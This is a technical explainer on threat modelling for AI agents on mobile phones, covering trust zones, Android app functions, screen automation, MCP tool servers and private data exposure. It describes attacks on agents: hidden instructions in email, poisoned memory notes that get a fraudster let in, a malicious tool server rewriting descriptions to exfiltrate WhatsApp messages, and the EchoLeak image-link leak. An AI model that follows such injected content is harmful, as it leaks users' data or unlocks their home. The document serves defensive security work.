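# Threat Modelling for AI Agents on Mobile Devices

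## What a phone agent is and what its threat model must answer

A mobile agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on a phone, through apps, system functions or the screen. The user asks for a result, such as a ride to the airport, and the model chooses the steps during the task, based on the text and images it has received so far. Older voice assistants could also set timers and place calls, but programmers had written each of those commands in advance. Some of the text a mobile agent receives comes from strangers. Threat modelling means working out how someone could use a system to cause harm and what its builders will do about it, preferably before they release it.

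### The agent loop

A mobile agent does everything by repeating one cycle. Software first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one decision: standing instructions, the user's request, results of earlier steps, screen content and memory. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call. A tool is a function that reads data or takes an action, such as "list events" or "unlock door". If the model calls a tool, ordinary code runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model decides again.

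In an invented example, a user tells a household assistant, "The plumber is at the door. Let him in if he's the one we booked." In the first round, the model calls the calendar tool, which returns an event, "Plumber, 10:00". In the second, it searches the user's email and finds the company's confirmation, with the plumber's name. In the third, it calls "unlock door", and in the fourth, it tells the user that the door is unlocked. If the model runs in the cloud, the assistant sends the context to a server in every round. The lock opens partly because of the content of an email, and the code that sends the unlock command cannot detect this.

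The characteristic weakness of agents is that the user's instructions and untrusted outside content end up in a single context with no barrier between them, as *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, a security analysis of phone agents, points out (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can therefore redirect an agent by writing instructions into content it will read. This is called indirect prompt injection ("indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent). Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, separates two results. In data poisoning, the agent performs the action the user wanted but with parameters the attacker chose, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent opens a web address that carries the email's text to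 the attacker. Apple's speakers say that solving the problem is an active area of research, and they advise developers to measure and reduce their exposure.

### Routes of action

A tool call can affect the world by several routes, and it is much easier to list what might go wrong with some than with others.

An app function is a typed action that agents can call without using the app's screen. In Android's version, AppFunctions, a developer marks a function in the app's code, such as "create task" with a title, a time and a place, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. A software library writes the marked functions into a schema file, and Android indexes the file. The agent then searches the index, picks a function and fills in the parameters. In Apple's counterpart, App Intents, an action that follows one of Apple's predefined schemas becomes one of the tools Siri's model can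 choose from. When agents act through app functions, a threat modeller has a finite list of actions to review, each with named parameters.

Screen automation has no such list. The agent operates an app much as a person would, by reading the screen, tapping and typing. In the design described in Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the user grants permission in a system dialog. The phone then runs the apps on a virtual display, a second screen that the user does not normally see. The assistant repeatedly captures an image of this display, infers the next tap and applies it. The approach is attractive because developers don't have to change their apps, but this also means that every button in an app is a potential action, including buttons added in later updates.

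On Android, only assistants with privileged permissions can use either of these routes to access other companies' apps. Independent developers have instead used interfaces built for other purposes. The Android Debug Bridge (ADB) lets a programmer control a phone from a computer, and accessibility services let software read and operate the screen on behalf of people with disabilities. Zou and colleagues count AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent among the agents that use such interfaces. Microsoft's *MobileAgent MCP Commands* describes another agent, which uses ADB to list the apps installed on the phone.

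The remaining route may bypass the phone's apps. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends that companies also offer functions from their own servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An agent can then call those servers directly, in which case any protections in the phone app do not apply.

One product may use several routes. Google's assistant, Gemini, completes a task through a connected app or service where it can and otherwise uses screen automation, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Google has also announced that Gemini works through AppFunctions with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers, and other developers can test their functions with it in a preview programme. Screen automation began in March 2026 with six apps.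 In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found 114 apps on the list that Google's servers send to phones with the stable release of Android 17. That count comes from a reporter's inspection, and a listing does not prove that the feature works with an app. Microsoft Word is listed, for example, but Gemini cannot operate it directly. When Siddiqui asked for a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato, Gemini filled the cart and left the payment to him. Google announced in November that it was extending the feature to the UK, India and Japan, and Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* lists Pixel 10, recent Samsung Galaxy and Motorola Signature 27 phones among the supported devices.

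Siri's documented way of acting in apps is to call typed functions through App Intents. Apple (2026) says App Intents also connect apps to Siri's "personal context understanding" and "onscreen awareness", so Siri takes in the screen as well. The new version of Siri arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026 as an opt-in beta. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* reported that at launch Apple withheld it from iPhones in the European Union and from China altogether. Apple opened the integration to all developers in November, but only as a preview. The first App Store submissions are expected in spring, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026).

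ByteDance's Doubao combines simulated taps with supported tools (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). Its consumer version came out in September 2026 on one new phone, the nubia NaviX Ultra, with phone operation still in beta. Apps can declare limits on automation, and ByteDance promises to respect an app's refusal (TechNode, 2026, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*).

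### What a threat model answers

A threat model is a structured account of a system, the harm someone could do through it, and how its builders respond. Security engineers commonly organise the work around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and was that enough?

To describe what is being built, a threat model first lists the assets, which are the things worth protecting. On a phone these include messages, money, access to accounts and the state of the home. It then divides the system into trust zones, each controlled by one party and covered by one set of security assumptions. The phone's operating system is one zone, a grocery app is another, and the model provider's servers are a third. Data and commands that pass between zones cross a trust boundary, where they need to be checked. For example, an email from a stranger crosses a trust boundary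 when the agent copies it into its context.

What can go wrong depends partly on the adversary, the person or organisation that might attack. A useful description of an adversary gives both their aim and their reach, such as a fraudster who can send mail but has never touched the phone, or a thief who holds the phone but cannot unlock it. Apple's speakers work out what can go wrong in an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, which has an agent that organises tea parties. They list everything that goes into the model's context and mark whatever outsiders can write as untrusted, including the calendar, since anyone can send an invitation. They then list the agent's actions and the side effect of each, meaning the change it makes outside the agent. Ordering tea spends money, a public post can leak private data, and deleting a photo may be irreversible.

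The exercise is short enough to do in an afternoon, and it catches many threats. But Apple's presenters consider only an external attacker, and a household also needs to consider people such as a visitor who speaks to the phone on the kitchen table or a former partner whose account still opens the front door. The threat model should also cover the agent's own mistakes. Google warns that Gemini might mistakenly place an order without permission, and gives almost the same outcome as an example of what an injected instruction could cause. A control on purchases would help in both cases.

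Answering the third question means choosing controls. Some are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code enforces them whatever the model outputs. Others are probabilistic and only make an attack less likely to succeed. Answering the last question requires tests and a frank statement of residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place. This question must be answered again as the system changes. For example, Siddiqui counted 106 apps on Google's automation list on 10 November 2026 and 114 two days later, on the next release of Android 17.

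### Why a phone differs from a server

Much of what companies have learned from running agents on servers also applies to phones. But on a well-run server, an administrator decides what software is present and can give the agent a narrow account made for its job. On a phone, the owner has already signed in to mail, bank, shopping and family chat apps, and an agent that uses screen automation operates those apps while they are logged in and full of data.

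How much of this the agent sees depends partly on its design. Zou and colleagues argue that an agent working from the screen needs to see all of it even to book a ticket, so it also sees message notifications and banking apps. That is a fair objection to an agent that captures the user's own display, but it applies less to Computer Control, which gives the agent a separate display for the chosen apps. Even then, a single shopping app may well show a home address and years of orders.

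The agent also shares the phone with apps from dozens of companies, any of which the owner may have installed without much thought. Zou and colleagues demonstrated that a malicious app with accessibility privileges could follow Doubao onto its virtual display and show it a false notice. There is no administrator to notice such an attack. Google tells users that monitoring tasks is their most important protection, but Gemini works in the background so that they can do something else, and few people are likely to do both.

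Someone other than the owner may pick up a lost or unattended phone. Apple's presenters warn that, because Siri answers from the lock screen, that person may be able to trigger an app's actions by voice while the phone is locked. ByteDance's Doubao instead uses a dedicated key that checks the owner's fingerprint as she presses it, so she can start a task without a second unlocking step, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026).

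Finally, people now use phones to control the devices around them. The same report describes Doubao switching on a bedroom air conditioner. This is called physical actuation, which means that an agent's output changes the physical world. The damage can extend beyond accounts that a bank or mail provider can restore.

### The household assistant

The plumber's visit is part of an entirely invented example. The assistant runs on the Android phone of an adult who lives with a partner and a young child. The phone's manufacturer preinstalls the assistant so that it can hold the privileged permissions. A model on a cloud provider's servers does all the planning.

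| Task | Tools | Route | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | list events, create event | app function | adds an entry that others may see |
| Mail | search mail, read mail | app function | sends mail text to the cloud model |
| Messages | send message | app function | discloses information to other people |
| Groceries | read the screen, tap, type | screen automation on a virtual display | spends money |
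| Front door | lock, unlock | cloud-connected service | secures or opens the home |
| Motorised windows | set opening from 0 to 100% | cloud-connected service | moves the windows |
| Boiler | switch on or off, set temperature | cloud-connected service | changes heat and hot water |

The lock, the windows and the boiler connect to a hub in the home. The assistant sends its commands to the hub maker's cloud service, which passes them to the hub. The grocery app holds a saved payment card and a delivery address. The assistant keeps a memory of short notes between tasks, such as the usual shopping list and the names of regular visitors. It responds to a spoken wake phrase, even when the phone is locked.

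This first version has hardly any controls. The user gives permission once, in an Android dialog, for the assistant to automate the grocery app. After that, the assistant executes every tool call the model returns. Unlike Gemini, it also checks out and pays.

Apple's presenters borrow a quick test for such a design from the software developer Simon Willison. He says an agent is most dangerous when it has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The presenters widen the third item to any action with a side effect. The household assistant meets all three conditions because it reads the family's mail, anyone who knows the address can write to that mailbox, and its tools include "send message" and "unlock door".

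## Mapping trust zones across the phone, the network and the cloud

When the household assistant unlocks the door for the plumber, it relies on software from the mail provider, the phone's manufacturer, the model provider and the hub maker. A map of trust zones shows what each party controls and where one party's software acts on input from another's.

### Drawing the map

The modeller first lists every component that stores, carries or changes data during a task, even mundane ones such as the home router, then groups them into trust zones by who controls them. One company's products may still belong in different zones. For example, the grocery chain wrote both its app and its servers, but the app runs on a phone where other software may interfere with it. The phone's manufacturer ships both Android and the assistant, but Android limits what the assistant can do, and the assistant handles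 text from strangers.

The next step is to draw each flow as an arrow labelled with the data or command it carries. The reply needs its own arrow because, with an agent, it is usually text that the model will read. The plumber's visit took four rounds, so data crossed between the phone and the model provider eight times.

The modeller marks a boundary wherever an arrow runs from one zone to another, and records what crosses it, whether and how each side verifies the other's identity, and what fails if the far side is hostile. The far side may be hostile even if it belongs to a respectable company, since an attacker may have taken over a server or an employee's account there.

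| Zone | Who controls it | Parts in the household example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | chip maker, phone manufacturer | key storage, fingerprint check, startup check |
| Operating system | phone manufacturer, Google | Android, its permission checks, the virtual display |
| Agent app | phone manufacturer | the assistant and its memory notes |
| Other apps | their developers | mail, calendar, messages, groceries, everything else on the phone |
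| Local network and accessories | the family, the device makers | router, hub, lock, windows, boiler |
| Model provider's cloud | model provider | the planning model, any request logs |
| Third-party services | hub maker, grocery chain, mail provider | the hub maker's cloud, the shop's servers, the mailbox |
| PC driving the phone | whoever uses the PC | none in normal use |

In the table of boundaries, the zone or component named second is the far side.

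| Boundary | What crosses | Who authenticates whom | What fails if the far side is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and secure hardware | requests to use keys, results of fingerprint checks | the hardware checks Android's signature at startup | keys and the screen lock protect nothing |
| Agent app and operating system | function calls, screen images, taps | Android checks the app's signature; the app has to trust Android | Android can read and forge everything the assistant handles |
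| Agent app and other apps | calls and taps out, results and screen content back | depends on the route (see below) | false data and hidden instructions enter the context |
| Agent app and model provider's cloud | the whole context out, a tool call or answer back | a certificate identifies the server, a token the account | the provider reads the family's mail and can return any tool call |
| Agent app and hub maker's cloud | commands out, device states back | a certificate and a token again | an attacker opens the door without using the assistant |
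| Hub maker's cloud and home hub | commands in, device states out | keys from the day the family paired the hub | the hub can move the devices itself or report an open door as locked |
| Mail app and mail provider | messages from anyone | a certificate identifies the server, a login the reader | forged messages reach the assistant |
| Grocery app and grocery chain | product text, prices, orders, payment | a certificate and the family's login | the assistant reads false text and pays a false price |
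| Phone and PC | debugging commands, taps, screen images | the owner approves the PC's key on the phone | whoever controls the PC can operate the phone |

Authentication only confirms identity. For example, a genuine mail server with a valid certificate will still deliver a fraudster's message. A robot or a drone would add rows much like the hub's, plus one for its companion app.

When an agent works through the screen, it and the other apps cannot reliably verify each other's identity. Zou and colleagues found that Doubao recognised apps by icons, text, package names or links without checking the developer's signature, so a fake app could take a real one's place. No standard lets an agent prove what it is, so an app cannot tell an agent's tap from a person's. The app must then either let its malware defences block the agent or relax them for everyone.

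### One app-function call on Android

App functions handle identity better. In the second round of the plumber's visit, the assistant calls the mail app's search function. The developer utzcoz traced such a call through Android's source code in March 2026, and later releases may differ in detail. The checks run in this order:

1. The assistant sends Android a request with the name of the mail app, the function and its parameters. Android compares the caller's user ID, a number it assigns to each app, with the app name in the request. It also verifies that the caller may act in the user profile it is addressing.
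2. Android consults the device policy, through which an employer can forbid app functions on a work phone.
3. Android checks that the assistant holds the permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS and has an access grant for this particular mail app.
4. Android looks up whether the function is on. An app can switch its own functions on and off, but not those of other apps.
5. Android finds the service in the mail app that runs functions, wakes the app and passes on the request, together with the caller's name and signing information.
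6. The mail app runs the search. Android returns the result to the assistant and adds an entry to its access history.

The mail app must also restrict access to its own function service. Android Developers, Google's reference site, instructs apps to require a further permission, BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE, from anything that connects to this service. The permission is meant to keep other apps from connecting directly and skipping Android's checks.

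The access grant matters most for the household, and the family may never have seen it. According to utzcoz, Android keeps an allowlist of agents, most of them identified by app name and signing certificate, and stores a separate decision for each pair of agent and target app. The manufacturer can ship the phone with some pairs already granted. The user can override these grants by refusing them later, but only if she knows they exist. The allowlist also includes Android's debugging shell by default, and someone can add more agents by changing a setting over the debugging connection. The table therefore needs its row for the PC, even though the family never uses one with the phone.

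All these checks cover who is calling and whether the function is available, but not where the parameters came from. In an example from Google, a user asks the agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the mail app, picks out the ingredients and calls the shopping-list app. Android handles these as two separate permitted calls. It can't track the text from the mailbox to the list because the text passes through the model, so the threat modeller has to add that data flow to the diagram.

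The access history records the agent, the target app, the time and duration, and the kind of interaction, which the agent itself reports. It omits the function's name and parameters, and Android deletes entries after seven days. After a burglary, the family could learn that the assistant had called the mail app but not what it had searched for.

Android restricts screen automation more tightly than app functions, because an agent with that access can see and press everything in an app. In utzcoz's account, only apps signed with known certificates can hold the necessary permission, and the user can allow one session, refuse it or allow all future ones. A strict mode confines the session to the apps the agent named in its request. Otherwise, it can open any app except the one that manages permissions. Android also refuses to start a session while the phone is locked. The sequence for app functions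 includes no such check, so if an assistant answers its wake phrase on a locked phone, a visitor could ask aloud for the family's mail unless the assistant or the mail app does its own check.

### One request to a cloud model

The household assistant adds the search result, the plumber's email, to the model's context and sends the whole context to the model provider over an ordinary encrypted connection. The router and the internet provider can see which server the phone contacts, when, and roughly how much it sends. The model provider decrypts the context's contents, and from then on their protection depends on the provider's own rules, staff and defences. Most cloud services work this way.

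Phone makers have built several systems that narrow this exposure, on the phone and in the cloud.

| System | Protects | Against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Compute Core (within Android) | sounds, screen content and similar data that features process on the phone | other apps, and direct network access by those features | a compromised Android |
| Protected KVM (beneath Android) | the memory of a separate virtual machine | a compromised Android kernel | flaws in the hypervisor, and anything the virtual machine hands back to Android |
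| Private AI Compute (Google's cloud) | a request on its way and during processing | Google's staff, intruders on the host machine | flaws in the hardware, traffic timing, trust in Google and its chip suppliers |
| Private Cloud Compute (Apple's cloud) | a request on its way and during processing | Apple's staff, intruders on the servers | flaws in Apple's chips or software, trust in Apple as the maker of both |

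Private Compute Core is an isolated part of Android whose features have no direct connection to the internet. Protected KVM is a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs several virtual machines on one device. It stops the main Android system from reading a protected machine's memory. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection depends entirely on the hypervisor's security, because no hardware enforces it.

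Private AI Compute is Google's attempt to extend such protection to its servers. The ordinary processors use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature that encrypts a program's memory and shuts out the host machine's operating system. For the chips that run the large models, Google's technical brief claims only that a hardened platform has properties "comparable to a typical TEE". According to The Hacker News (2025), nobody can open a command shell on the model chips, relays run by outside companies hide the phone's network address, and anonymous tokens keep the user's login separate from the request.

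Google hired the security firm NCC Group to look for weaknesses. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an architecture review followed by detailed work on selected components. The reviewers found that timing patterns in the address-hiding relay could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many simultaneous users creates noise. That reasoning is plausible against a passing observer but less convincing against someone who watches one family for months. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter's more basic objection that researchers have published attacks on trusted execution environments and that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access.

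Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a similar design on servers with Apple's own chips. The iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple designed the servers to keep nothing after they reply and to give its administrators no access. Outside researchers can inspect the software.

Some requests from a phone agent may not get this treatment. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* mentions Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute and protected KVM as alternatives, and only for ambient data in features that act unprompted, such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions. It does not say that app automation runs inside any of them, and it says that many features use the same infrastructure as Google's other products. A threat modeller therefore has to find out which infrastructure each feature uses.

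Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, describes a "trusted boundary" around data that one might expect to stay on the phone. A trust map should still show this as a separate zone, because Google operates it and the phone's owner does not. Securing the servers also does not make the content of a request safe. A fraudster's forged confirmation can still reach the model through the private connection, and the model can respond with a tool call that unlocks a door.

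### When the providers distrust one another

If the manufacturer moved the model onto the phone, the family's data would travel less, but the model's developer would be placing valuable weights on a stranger's device, and the assistant's developer would be exposing its instructions. AgenTEE, the prototype from Abdollahi and colleagues, addresses the case in which the model provider, the agent provider and the app providers distrust one another and the phone's operating system.

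The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to the processor architecture used in most phones. It adds isolated virtual machines called realms, whose memory neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read. The agent, the model and each third-party app get their own realm. To set one up, the phone loads a public software image that contains no secrets. The realm then connects to its owner's server and presents a token, signed by the phone's firmware, that identifies exactly what software is running. If the token is correct, the owner sends the secret part, such as the model's weights. Realms check each other in a similar way before exchanging data through shared memory that the operating system cannot see. An ordinary app outside the realms passes the user's requests in.

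All parties must still trust the processor and its firmware, but they no longer need to trust a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines of code, because a monitor of about 27,000 lines enforces the isolation. Physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour are out of scope.

No phone on sale supported the architecture when the team ran its tests, so it used an open-source imitation on a small development board. It ran a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, both under AgenTEE and as ordinary processes. A complete query took roughly 4 to 5% longer under AgenTEE. For model inference alone, the increase reached 6.57% in one case. The hardware was so slow that a chatbot query to the larger model took almost five minutes with or without protection. The team expects much shorter times on modern phones but acknowledges that it can't predict them exactly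 from the prototype. If inference becomes far faster but the fixed time added by isolation doesn't shrink as much, the percentage increase could be larger.

AgenTEE also assumes that users trust their own phones. It does little for a family that fears spyware on the phone, because the spyware can read each request before it enters a realm. Running the model inside a realm also doesn't stop it from reading the fraudster's email, as the cloud model did.

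### Remote tool servers

If the hub maker offers control of the lock, the windows and the boiler through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), none of Android's checks on app functions apply. The companies at either end of the connection decide what replaces them. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), authorisation is optional in the protocol and many implementations have no authentication.

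Commands and results cross this boundary, and so do a tool server's descriptions of its tools, which the model reads when it decides what to call. The server's operator can therefore influence the agent before it calls any of those tools, and perhaps while it is working on something unrelated. In one demonstration that the NSA recounts, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into handing over WhatsApp messages. That server had presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. Many systems let a server change its capabilities in this way without asking the user for approval again.

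The WhatsApp server and the malicious one never communicate directly, so a map would show no arrow between them, but the agent's context connects them. In the household's case, the hub maker's tool server shares a context with every other server the family connects, including a novelty recipe service. The NSA recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones and keeping tools for sensitive data apart from public ones.

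A server's risks also depend on where it runs and who shares it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide, distinguishes servers on the user's own machine, servers for a single customer and servers that many customers share. A local server typically has the same privileges as the user who runs it, so one on a PC that controls the phone can reach whatever she can reach on that PC. The hub maker's server would serve all its customers, and only the hub maker can isolate them from one another. Asana, a work-management company, had a flaw in its tool server in May 2025 that mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. A similar flaw at the hub maker could show one family whether another family's door is locked. The coalition also advises using the service provider's own server. Using a third party's server for the same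 lock would give another company the ability to unlock the door.

### When the cloud and the device disagree

Some failures at a boundary need no attacker. The hub maker's cloud keeps a record of each device's state, and the assistant may hold a copy in its context or memory. Suppose the user's partner unlocks the front door from inside while the home's internet connection is down. The cloud's record still lists the door as locked, so when the user asks from work, the assistant says it is locked. Zou and colleagues call this state desynchronisation. They attribute it to slow updates and to deliberate manipulation, such as false sensor data, and warn that an agent with outdated information cannot tell that anything is wrong.

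Lost replies cause a related problem. If the assistant submits the grocery order and the confirmation fails to arrive, the model tries again and the family gets two deliveries. A command such as "Set windows to 40%" is safe to repeat because the result is the same each time, a property called idempotency. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency directly, and many developers overlook it.

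A map can record this risk by noting, for each state, where the authoritative copy is, who can change it and how old the agent's copy may be. For the front door, the authoritative copy is the position of the bolt.

### Other ways to divide the system

The map so far divides the system by who controls each part. The advantage is that every zone has an owner who is responsible for fixes, but the map can miss an attack through the assistant's memory. For example, a fraudster emails the family, and hidden instructions in the message make the assistant record him as a regular visitor. Three weeks later he rings the bell and the assistant lets him in. The email crossed several boundaries, but the note never left the agent app's zone, so under the map's rules the assistant was reading its own trusted data.

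*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) divides the system into five zones by position in the agent loop: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. These are stages that an attack passes through, and one company may control several of them. The modeller picks an entry point and follows a concrete attack from zone to zone. Schneider's related talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, supplies questions for each crossing. For the step from memory to the next plan, he asks whether stored notes carry a record of their origin, a check that catches the fraudster's note.

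Schneider mainly criticises checking components one at a time, often with STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats such as spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. He uses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in June 2025, to show what this misses. Researchers sent a user an email with hidden instructions. When she later asked Copilot about her mail, it built an image link containing private text, and her browser loaded the image from an external server. The mail intake, the retrieval, the model access and the connectors would each have passed a review. Schneider still uses STRIDE for individual components, and adds MAESTRO, a seven-layer model from the Cloud Security Alliance, to check that he has not skipped part of the technology.

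His zones are weaker on risks outside the loop. An attacker who takes over the family's account with the hub maker can open the door without sending the agent anything. The zones also don't show that the model provider can read the mail, since that can happen without anything malicious being sent.

Zou and colleagues divide the problem into four lifecycle stages: identity, perception, cognition and execution. Examining the identity stage revealed the mutual confusion between Doubao and the apps it operates, which is easy to miss when starting from hostile input. They place memory poisoning under cognition. But the scheme grew out of black-box tests of one product that works through the screen, and it concentrates on the phone, so its last stage does not extend to the hub maker's cloud or the lock.

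In 2024, Yulong Yang and colleagues proposed a way of modelling threats to mobile agents that operate apps through the screen, and derived 34 attacks that they described as previously unreported. This was a useful early sign of how large the problem was, but the method is now mainly of historical interest. The list predates Android's app functions, so it can't replace examining the permission and grant checks on a current phone.

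For the household assistant, it makes sense to map the trust zones by who controls them, then trace attacks through the agent loop across that map. Where the two views differ, as they do for the memory notes, the modeller should add a boundary. A note that began as a stranger's email then needs checking each time the assistant reads it.

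## Listing the private data the agent can see

A data inventory lists what the agent actually receives, including data about people who have never used it. It replaces broad labels such as "mail", which marks the arrow from the assistant to the model provider on the household's trust map. That label covers a plumber's confirmation, a letter from a hospital and a friend's account of her divorce.

### Building the inventory

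The modeller runs each task on a test phone, captures everything that enters the context, and gives every tool result and every screen its own row. Function names are a poor substitute for captured data, since a tool called "search mail" may return one message or twenty. Each row answers six questions:

1. What data came back, including data nobody asked for?
2. How sensitive is it?
3. Does the task need it?
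4. Which parties process it?
5. How long does each of them keep it?
6. Which tool could later send it out?

A three-point scale is enough to rate sensitivity. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 1 to identity and preferences, 2 to private messages and signs of pregnancy or parenting, and 3 to health, financial, legal and immigration matters. For a household with a connected lock, anything that reveals when the house is empty or how to get in should also be a 3.

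The retention period is often the hardest entry to fill in. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) mentions model services that keep requests in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and keep some stored conversations longer. Switching off a product's history may only shorten the period. In 2025, the email company Tuta reported that Gemini kept data for up to 72 hours with its activity setting off, according to TechSpot's *Android is letting Google's AI access WhatsApp, texts, and calls*.

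The table gives part of the inventory for the household assistant, assuming that its model provider keeps logs for 30 days.

| Tool or screen | Data returned | Sensitivity | Needed for the task | Processed by, and kept for | Could leave through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List events | the plumber's appointment | 1 | yes | phone; model provider, 30 days | send message, create event |
| Search mail | the confirmation and four unrelated messages | up to 3 | the confirmation | phone; model provider, 30 days | send message, create event, text typed in the grocery app |
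| Grocery app's screens | products, prices, address, past orders, recommendations | up to 3 | products, prices, address | phone; grocery chain, unknown; model provider, 30 days | the same tools |
| Memory notes | shopping list, names of regular visitors | 3 | one or two notes | phone, until someone deletes them; model provider, 30 days | the same tools |
| Spoken request | the user's words, other people's speech | up to 3 | the user's words | phone; model provider, 30 days | the same tools |

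The last column includes tools that few people would think of as ways to send data. Creating a calendar event with guests sends them an invitation, and the grocery app has a box for notes to the driver. The agent could still send data through both if "send message" were removed.

### Sources particular to phones

Notifications bring together content from many apps, including apps the user never connected to the agent. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reports that Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, surprised a Meta employee by reminding her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta responded that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*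 reports that Google also said Android users must deliberately grant notification access. These accounts may be compatible if the employees approved the permission during setup without realising that it covered every app.

One-time codes also arrive in notifications, texts and emails. A code expires within minutes, but until then it may be all a fraudster needs to finish signing in to the family's bank. Many services also email password-reset links, so the inventory should treat "search mail" as potential access to other accounts. Features that make an agent more reliable can expose codes for longer. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a modified version of Android for agents, adds a buffer that keeps short-lived notifications so that the agent doesn't miss them. The system is designed to replace sensitive values before the agent reads them, but a buffer without that step would keep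 the codes too.

Denying the agent the location permission removes only one source of location data. The family's address also appears in the grocery app, a weather widget may show their town, and photos often store the coordinates of where they were taken. The microphone picks up everyone in the room, so a spoken request from the kitchen may include the child's voice or half of the partner's phone call. Contacts and messages contain mostly data about other people, who cannot change any settings on the user's phone.

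Autofill stores addresses, payment cards and passwords. Users must opt in to connect Gemini to Google's autofill service, and according to Google's help page, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over when a task needs a password or payment details. Google also advises against using screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information. That advice is hard to follow when ordering groceries, because an address that the phone fills in can appear in the agent's next screenshot.

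The agent also creates private data. Zhao and colleagues divide its memory into lasting preferences, temporary notes for one task, and sensitive values that the agent holds only as references. The household assistant keeps everything in one set of notes with no expiry date, so the inventory should record where each note came from and when to delete it. The inventory also needs rows for logs and system copies. Courtroom notes quoted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* (2026) describe iPhones that stored previews of Signal messages in internal memory if the owner allowed previews on the lock screen. Apple has since patched this. Google has announced a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours, which would also need a row.

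### Why a screen exposes more than a function

A screen can expose more data to an agent than an app function, which returns only the fields its developer chose. Designers put everything they think a person might want on a screen, and people ignore most of it. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, an agent shopped for sunglasses in a mock store, and its screenshots also contained recommendations for pregnancy and baby products. An agent also passes through other screens on the way to the right one, such as the home screen with its app icons. The tasks Cen and colleagues recorded took an average of 11.4 screenshots each.

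A simple measure makes the two routes comparable:

excess exposure = 1 − (fields needed / fields exposed)

Suppose the user says, "Tell my partner when the plumber is coming." The assistant needs three fields from the calendar: the event's title, date and start time. A function that looks up a single event returns these and the end time. If the assistant read the calendar app's day view instead, it would see 14 fields: those four, the account name, and the title, start time and end time of each of three other events. These counts are illustrative.

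| Route | Fields needed | Fields exposed | Excess exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function returning one event | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Function returning the whole day | 3 | 13 | 77% |
| Day view on the screen | 3 | 14 | 79% |

A function that returns the whole day exposes almost as much as the screen does. Replacing screen automation with a function therefore helps privacy only if the function returns the answer to a narrow question.

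The measure does not account for differences in sensitivity, so the end time of the plumber's visit counts as much as the title of the partner's job interview. It also leaves out inferences from combined data, such as when a month of routine appointments reveals that the house is usually empty at certain times. The result changes if the modeller counts an address as four fields rather than one. The measure is useful for comparing two designs for the same task, but much less useful for comparing products.

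### What researchers have measured

Cen and colleagues tested how much a model can infer from an agent's screenshots. They invented 50 people, had an agent carry out tasks in 16 Android apps, and planted 2,960 details about these people in the screenshots, covering 25 kinds of private data. They planted about two-thirds of the details by setting up the phone or app beforehand, and used an image generator to add the rest. They then tested whether five vision-language models, which take both images and text, could find the details and reconstruct each person's profile from the whole series of screenshots. The assumed adversary is the model provider, or someone with access to its logs, who only looks at what the agent sends in normal use.

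GPT-5-mini did best, with a recognition rate of 74.7% in the paper's results section, although the abstract gives the highest rate as 82.5%. When the researchers let GPT-5-mini revise a profile over several rounds, it got 71.2% of the attributes right, compared with 41.7% when they asked for a free description. It scored between 87% and 93% on identifiers such as names and phone numbers, but most models got less than half of the habits and preferences right. Much of this "profiling" is therefore reading text on the screen. The smallest model found 61.3% of explicit details and 30.7% of those that required inference. This gap was narrower in stronger models, so newer ones will probably infer more.

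On unmodified screenshots, GPT-5-mini recognised 81.2% of the private details and got 72.4% of the profiles right, which largely answers the concern that the planted details were easier to spot than real ones. The study measures what a provider could do with the screenshots and gives no evidence that any provider does this.

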